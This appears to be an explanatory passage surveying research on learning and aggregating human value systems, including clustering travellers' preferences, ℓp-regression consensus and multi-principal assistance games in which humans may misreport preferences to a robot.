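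There are three measures of how good such a description is. All use discordance, the share of compared pairs that two rankings order differently.

- Coherence is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared grounding and each person's own ranking under a value. It measures agreement about meaning.
- Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and those of her cluster.
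- Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar clusters. It is 0 if two clusters make all the same choices.

Suppose six travellers want comfort, four want low fares, and the two groups prefer different routes in 40% of comparisons. A single cluster that follows the majority has a representativeness of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, but it matches the minority's preferences in only 60% of comparisons. With one cluster for each group, representativeness rises to 1 and conciseness is 0.4. Splitting the comfort group into two identical clusters would leave representativeness at 1 and reduce conciseness to 0.

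The learning algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the cluster that best predicts her choices and adjusting the clusters' weights and the grounding (a neural network) to predict those choices better. It prioritizes coherence with a penalty that grows whenever coherence falls below the best level reached so far. Occasionally it adds or removes a cluster at random, or disturbs the network, to avoid settling on the first passable answer.

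### Swiss train passengers

The researchers tried this on a survey of 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway, the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. These are the averages over ten runs with three clusters:

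| People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Business travellers make up 23% of the cluster that values time, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers make up 16% of the cluster that values low cost, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so this is good evidence that the clusters reflect something real. But they may reflect the trip more than the person. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip, perhaps with her employer's money, may look for the cheapest ticket for a trip of her own.

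Clustering improved the predictions only modestly. A single set of weights predicted 80.7% of choices, two clusters 81.5% and three 84.5%. The researchers' formula, conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness), favoured two clusters, but they preferred three because two hardly improved on one. The algorithm always used as many clusters as it could. The number of groups therefore depended partly on the researchers' judgment, and such a choice can determine whether a group as small as 38 people appears at all.

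Explaining choices through named values also sacrifices some predictive accuracy. An ordinary reward model, which treated all the passengers as one person and ignored the three values, predicted 96.4% of the choices, though a flexible network can achieve some of that accuracy by memorising them. Its rankings agreed with the definitions of the values only about half the time or less, so it could not have been used to find out what the passengers cared about.

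### Firefighters and cars

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* applies the same model to tasks in which one action leads to another, unlike the single choices in the train passenger survey. One simulated society has 15 firefighters with five different value systems. The other has 28 agents with 14 value systems, who drive a car and weigh achievement, safety and comfort.

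The new algorithm learns the values and how to act at the same time. At regular intervals, randomly chosen agents compare trajectories from its recent experience, both overall and under each value. The paper tests it against the earlier clustering algorithm, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and against PbMORL, which learns several rewards but does not group agents. In the table, utility loss is the most utility anyone could lose, whatever their weights, under the learned behaviour compared with the best known behaviour.

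| | Earlier algorithm | PbMORL | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters, average coherence | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| Firefighters, utility loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Cars, representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Cars, average coherence | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| Cars, utility loss | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The earlier algorithm ordered 91.5% of the firefighters' comparisons correctly, yet the behaviour it produced was useless. Its rewards worked for trajectories like those it was trained on, but maximising a reward involves searching for new trajectories, which can include ones the reward wrongly favours. The questions about recent behaviour let the agents correct such errors.

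The new algorithm found four or five clusters among the firefighters, close to the true five. It found only four to six among the 14 value systems in the car society, but these represented 91% of the agents' preferences. The closest clusters differed in fewer than 5% of comparisons, and sometimes two clusters with different weights led to identical behaviour. Results also varied noticeably between runs.

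### Do people mean the same thing?

All this work assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption for fields such as medicine, where there is some consensus about terms like "autonomy", but they admit it may fail in multicultural societies.

None of the experiments tests what happens when people disagree about what a value means. In the train study, the researchers wrote one definition of each value in terms of the timetable and the fare, and applied it to everyone without asking the passengers what comfort meant to them. The perfect coherence of 1 shows that the network learned the researchers' definitions. In the two simulated societies, all the agents share one grounding by construction, so the new algorithm's coherence of 0.75 for comfort in the car society is a learning error.

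The network's measure of comfort on trains may be misleading. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of comparisons, each route was better on only one of the two, or they tied on one, so the network could rank either route as more comfortable. With a single cluster, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that the model exploited this freedom. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever best predicted the choices, and some of the 262 people labelled comfort lovers may have been labelled that way for the same reason.

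Suppose that Ana hates changing trains, Ben hates waiting for them, and both care only about comfort. Ana picks a direct train that runs once an hour. Ben picks a faster route with one change and a train every 15 minutes. If the shared grounding defines direct trains as more comfortable, Ben appears to have chosen against comfort, and the algorithm will assign him a high weight on speed to account for his choice. It thus treats a disagreement about what comfort means as a disagreement about how much comfort matters, and it may next recommend Ben a fast train with a long wait.

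A survey that asked people directly could detect this. If two halves of a society mean different things by fairness, and the two meanings rank 40% of pairs differently, then any shared grounding misrepresents half the people on those pairs, so coherence cannot exceed 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 with any algorithm.

Even perfect coherence would leave room for disagreement, because it compares only orderings. A counterexample in the train paper's supplement shows why this matters. Suppose a traveller prefers a fast route to a cheap one, and the cheap one to a compromise. Here are two groundings for speed and cheapness:

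| Route | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cheap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Compromise | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Both groundings rank the three routes the same way for speed and for cheapness, so both are perfectly coherent. With the first, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give total scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the traveller's preferences. With the second, no weights work, because preferring the fast route to the cheap one requires more weight on speed, while preferring the cheap one to the compromise requires more weight on cheapness. The researchers use this example to argue for learning the grounding and the weights together. The example also shows that two people who rank the routes identically under each value can still disagree about how much better one route is than another, and a shared grounding can represent only one of their views.

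### One value system for everyone

A ticket app can recommend different routes to different clusters without settling their disagreements, but a tax applies to every cluster, so choosing one requires settling them.

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) compute a single consensus from people's individual judgements. Each person grades actions under each value from −1 to 1, as in the method of Serramia and colleagues, and states how strongly she prefers one value to another. People can therefore disagree about what a value means as well as how much it matters. In the paper's example, wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, whereas Asian cultures may favour white.

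The consensus grade x is the one closest to the grades x₁, x₂, … that people gave, where the distance is

U_p = (Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x|^p)^(1/p).

The weight wᵢ is the person's influence, and the number p, which is at least 1, sets how heavily large disagreements count. (This p is unrelated to the function p above.) The full method adds up such terms over all actions and values, and does the same for the preferences between values. Finding the minimum is a standard problem called ℓp-regression, which fast algorithms can solve.

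Suppose five people with equal influence rate wearing black as a sign of respect. Three give it 0.8, one gives it 0.6 and one gives it −1.

| p | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 3.76 | 1.08 |
| ∞ | −0.10 | 4.30 | 0.90 |

At p = 1 the consensus is the median, which ignores how far away a dissenter is. At p = 2 it is the mean, and as p grows without limit it approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest grades. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest disagreement anyone has with the consensus.

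At the egalitarian end, the consensus doesn't depend on how many people hold each view or on their influence weights. If a thousand more people graded black at 0.8, the value in the last row would still be −0.10. In the tax society, suppose the 190 honest agents grade fining evaders at 1 and the ten evaders grade it at −1. The consensus is then 1 for p = 1, 0.9 for p = 2 and 0 for p = ∞. The egalitarian rule is meant to protect minorities, but it also protects tax evaders unless someone decides beforehand that their preferences don't count.

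The mathematics does not determine which value of p to use. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice to decision-makers and show what follows from it. This is reasonable, but it moves the original disagreement to a parameter that few citizens would recognise as a moral question.

The method also merges the meanings of values separately from their importance, so it takes the value-by-value route in Sierra and colleagues' scheme. For Ana and Ben, any p above 1 gives a consensus of 0 for fairness, 0 for equality, and no preference between the two. The consensus is therefore neutral about a change that both fully support, each judging by the only value they care about. Averaging meanings can produce one that nobody holds. For example, if half the mourners think only black is respectful and half think only white is, the consensus is that neither colour matters.

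The 2024 follow-up, *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, both estimates the individual value systems and merges them. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) finds only one method proposed so far for merging value systems, and argues that the right approach depends on the alignment problem.

### One robot, several people

Merging people's preferences depends on accurate reports of them, and people may have reasons to misstate them. Suppose the dissenter at the funeral really grades black at −0.4. With p = ∞, an honest answer makes the consensus 0.2, but claiming −1 lowers it to −0.1, which is closer to her real grade. With p = 1, exaggerating doesn't change the consensus, because the median stays at 0.8.

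In the two-player assistance game, the human has no reason to mislead the robot, since both receive the same reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show how people can have a reason to mislead a robot that serves several of them. (In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another acts.) The robot maximises a combination of everyone's rewards, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person, but each human maximises only her own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

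The office robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and Ana and Ben both benefit from whatever it makes. Ana's weight on paperclips is θ = 0.1 and Ben's is 0.6. Each tells the robot a value of θ, and the robot maximises the sum of their rewards.

| Ben reports | Robot makes | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the truth | 90 staples | 81 | 36 | 117 |
| 1, an exaggeration | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |

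Ben gains 14 by exaggerating, and Ana loses 31. Exaggerating too wouldn't help her, because the robot would still make 50 of each if she claimed that θ = 0.

A cleverer robot might try to correct for this, but there is a limit to how well it can do so. Fickinger and colleagues call a method of turning human behaviour into robot behaviour "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Using a voting theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, they show that only two kinds of deterministic method are straightforward if people care little about their own demonstrations compared with what the robot does later. One restricts the robot to two possible trajectories, and the other lets one person decide. Letting the robot choose at random adds only mixtures of similar methods.

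With two options, a person can't do better than to vote for the one she prefers. With three or more, her best vote may depend on how the others vote, as Ben's did.

Demonstrations are as open to manipulation as reports. Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people who each show a robot one path through a 5 × 6 grid. The robot pools the two paths, infers a single reward with maximum-entropy IRL, and acts on it. The second person chooses a path that balances her own reward along the way against the effect on the robot. To steer the robot, she aims for feature totals of

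2 × (the totals she wants from the robot) − (the totals the first person showed),

so that the average of the two demonstrations comes out as she wants. If she wants a total of 10 for some feature and the first person showed 2, she aims for 18.

Her best path was the honest one when the first person's goals were similar to hers, but not when their goals were opposed. These two cases, in which she knows both the robot's algorithm and the other person's path, are enough to prove that this method is not straightforward. They don't show how often real people would manipulate a robot or how much they would gain.

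### Making lies expensive

A person who demonstrates something she doesn't want has to live with the result of the demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues build their remedy on this cost. They write a person's total payoff as

α · (reward from her own demonstration) + (1 − α) · (reward from what the robot does),

where α is the weight on her own part.

For example, Ana shares a kitchen with four other people. Soup is worth 0.6 to her, salad 0.4 and a sandwich nothing. Everyone first makes one dish for themselves, and the robot then makes whichever dish the most people made, with a coin toss to break ties. Two of the others make salad and two make sandwiches. If Ana makes soup, the robot tosses a coin between salad and sandwiches, which is worth 0.2 to her on average. If she makes salad, the robot makes salad, which is worth 0.4 to her.

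| Ana makes | Her own meal | Robot's meal, on average | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, honestly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.4α |
| Salad, tactically | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Honesty is the better choice if α is above 0.5, that is, if she cares more about her own cooking than about the robot's.

In a second paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, published that December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove a result of this kind for a version of apprenticeship learning in which people work first and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. In games they call "collegial", people earn enough of the rewards through their own actions that their work reveals their preferences straightforwardly. This avoids Gibbard's theorem because people benefit directly from their actions, unlike ordinary voters, who get nothing from the act of voting.

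The condition is harder to meet when the robot is more useful, because the more work the robot does, the smaller the share that people earn themselves. In the office, each person makes two items and the robot makes 90 or more. If the kitchen robot cooked a hundred meals for every one of Ana's, α would be about 0.01, and she would do better to make salad.

The robot also has to learn more than each person's favourite. Suppose soup, salad and sandwiches are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. Salad has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither Ana nor Ben would choose it for themselves. A robot with a single human can do well by copying her most frequent choice, but Fickinger and colleagues find the problem harder with several people.

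Human error can help the robot learn Ana's preferences. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 5, she makes soup 70.5% of the time, salad 25.9% and a sandwich 3.5%, and the robot can work out from these frequencies that salad is a close second. If she never made mistakes, she would always make soup, and the robot couldn't tell how she ranks the other two.

In the first paper's proposal, the robot decides in each round whether to act itself or hand control to one of the people. It sees that person's choice but not their reward. Fickinger and colleagues argue that people have fewer opportunities to benefit from lying when they vote by demonstration, and they use the robot's control over who acts to encourage people to reveal more than their first choice. They assume that each person's rewards over all the options add up to 1. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming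 to care more about everything, but it also means that a person with a severe food allergy counts as having no more at stake than someone with a mild preference between meals.

Fickinger and colleagues mention another remedy from economics, which is to charge people for the harm their statements do to others. Without Ben, the office robot would make 90 staples and Ana would get 81. If he reports the truth, she still gets 81, so he pays nothing and keeps his 36. If he exaggerates, she gets 50, so he pays 31 and ends up with 19. The charge leaves Ben worse off if he lies, but calculating it requires a common unit for his paperclips and her staples. If that unit is money, the same charge may deter a poor colleague but not a rich one.
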